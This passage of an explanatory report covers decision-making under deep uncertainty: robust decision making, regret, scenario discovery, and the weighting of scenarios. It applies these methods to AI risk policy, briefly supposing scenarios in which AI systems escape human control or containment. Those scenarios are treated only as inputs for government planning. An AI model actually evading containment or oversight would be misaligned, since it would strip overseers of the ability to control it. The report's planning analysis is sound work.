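Treating the choice of structure as an input, as the previous section recommended, helps only with structures that somebody has thought of. Having a second team model the same risk without seeing the first team's work, then comparing the rankings as well as the totals, is probably more informative. If the same input ranks first for occurrence in both models, that result is less likely to be an accident of one team's equations.

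### The case against probabilities

Some researchers object to giving the inputs probabilities at all. They call a situation "deeply uncertain" if people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, or if all they know is that they do not know. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains the main argument against relying on a best guess. The evidence may be compatible with many different probabilities, and a policy that is best under one may be disastrous under another.

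Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The evidence is compatible with an annual probability of disaster anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the best guess is 0.1%. The expected loss at the best guess is $10 million a year, so the safeguard does not seem worth buying. Going without it saves an expected $14 million a year if the true probability is 0.01%, but costs an expected $85 million a year if it is 1%.

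The philosopher John Broome disagrees. He accepts that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but recommends making the best estimate possible and maximising expected value, because the theory behind this is well founded. The example is less of a problem for him than it appears, because the mistake was to use a single value for the probability instead of its whole distribution. If that distribution is log-uniform over the probability's range, the average is about 0.21%, the expected loss is over $21 million and the safeguard is worth buying. But critics can reply that the log-uniform distribution is also a guess, and that another choice could reverse the decision again.

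### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Its aim is to find a policy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample the inputs widely to create hundreds or thousands of futures.
2. Run every candidate policy in every future.
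3. Find the ranges of inputs in which each policy fails.
4. Revise the policies to deal with those failures and test them again.

Analysts often measure performance by regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result any candidate policy achieves in the same future. In the safeguard example, the largest regret is $85 million a year without the safeguard and $14 million with it, so buying it is the more robust choice.

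Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. They tested the policies in a simulated economy, using 1,611 sets of input values to represent the plausible futures. Using both policies could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology brought increasing returns with use or people learned about it by adopting it.

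Step 3, scenario discovery, begins like the regional sensitivity analysis described earlier, by sorting the runs into failures and successes. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a combination of ranges for a few inputs that contains many failures and few successes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) recommends Latin hypercube sampling as a convenient way to create the futures. When the analyst has no probabilities, its slices have equal width instead of equal probability.

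Suppose that a containment policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The algorithm finds that 150 of these failures are among the 180 futures in which AI capability is in the top 30% of its range and detecting an intrusion takes more than a week. These 180 futures contain 75% of the failures, and the policy fails in 83% of them. The policymaker now knows to improve detection, and can test whether faster detection prevents most of the failures.

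An analyst can do this separately for occurrence and severity by defining failure in two ways. The policy might count as failing on occurrence if the probability of an event exceeds 1% a year, and on severity if an event would overwhelm the emergency services. The boxes may involve different inputs, as the two rankings do.

### Proposals for AI

Several recent proposals would apply these ideas to AI. Mengesha suggests a public register in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance, for a set of scenarios, what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority in charge would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues for computer models that generate thousands of scenarios, so that organisations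 can design policies that work in almost all of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one predicted date. Planners would revise their assumptions when they saw agreed warning signs, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

Mengesha and colleagues went furthest in applying the approach. They collected scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, chosen for variety rather than likelihood. They then rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each scenario. Under most of the decision rules they tried, the top two capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. When they counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome of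 a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the most of any capability.

These results are only an illustration. The researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also had no simulation model, so they could not search sampled inputs for regions of failure. A full application would need a model like those described in the earlier sections, including equations for how each policy changes the inputs.

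### Weighing the scenarios

Robust decision making still requires weighing scenarios, because the mix of scenarios can determine which policy is chosen. Suppose that policy A fails in 10% of misuse scenarios and 50% of loss-of-control scenarios, while policy B fails in 30% and 20%. If 80 of 100 scenarios concern misuse and the rest concern loss of control, A fails in 18 and B in 28. If only 20 concern misuse, A fails in 42 and B in 22.

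Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weights, but that adding weights brings back the predictions the method is meant to avoid. In their example, 12 of 15 US disaster-planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a similar objection to robust decision making, which is that one early measure of robustness, the share of possible outcomes that are acceptable, leads to the same choices as treating every outcome as equally likely. They think supporters of the approach may be able to answer this objection.

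Counting failures also gives a narrow failure the same weight as a catastrophic one, while minimising the largest regret can let a single extreme scenario determine the choice. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this ambiguity about what "robust" means as one criticism of the method.

The method can still make the judgement about weights much easier. If one policy fails less often in every kind of scenario, and its failures are no worse, nobody has to agree on the weights. In the example above, A fails less often than B only if more than 60% of the weight is on misuse. The decision-makers then only have to judge whether the weight on misuse should be above or below 60%, and don't need an exact probability for each scenario.
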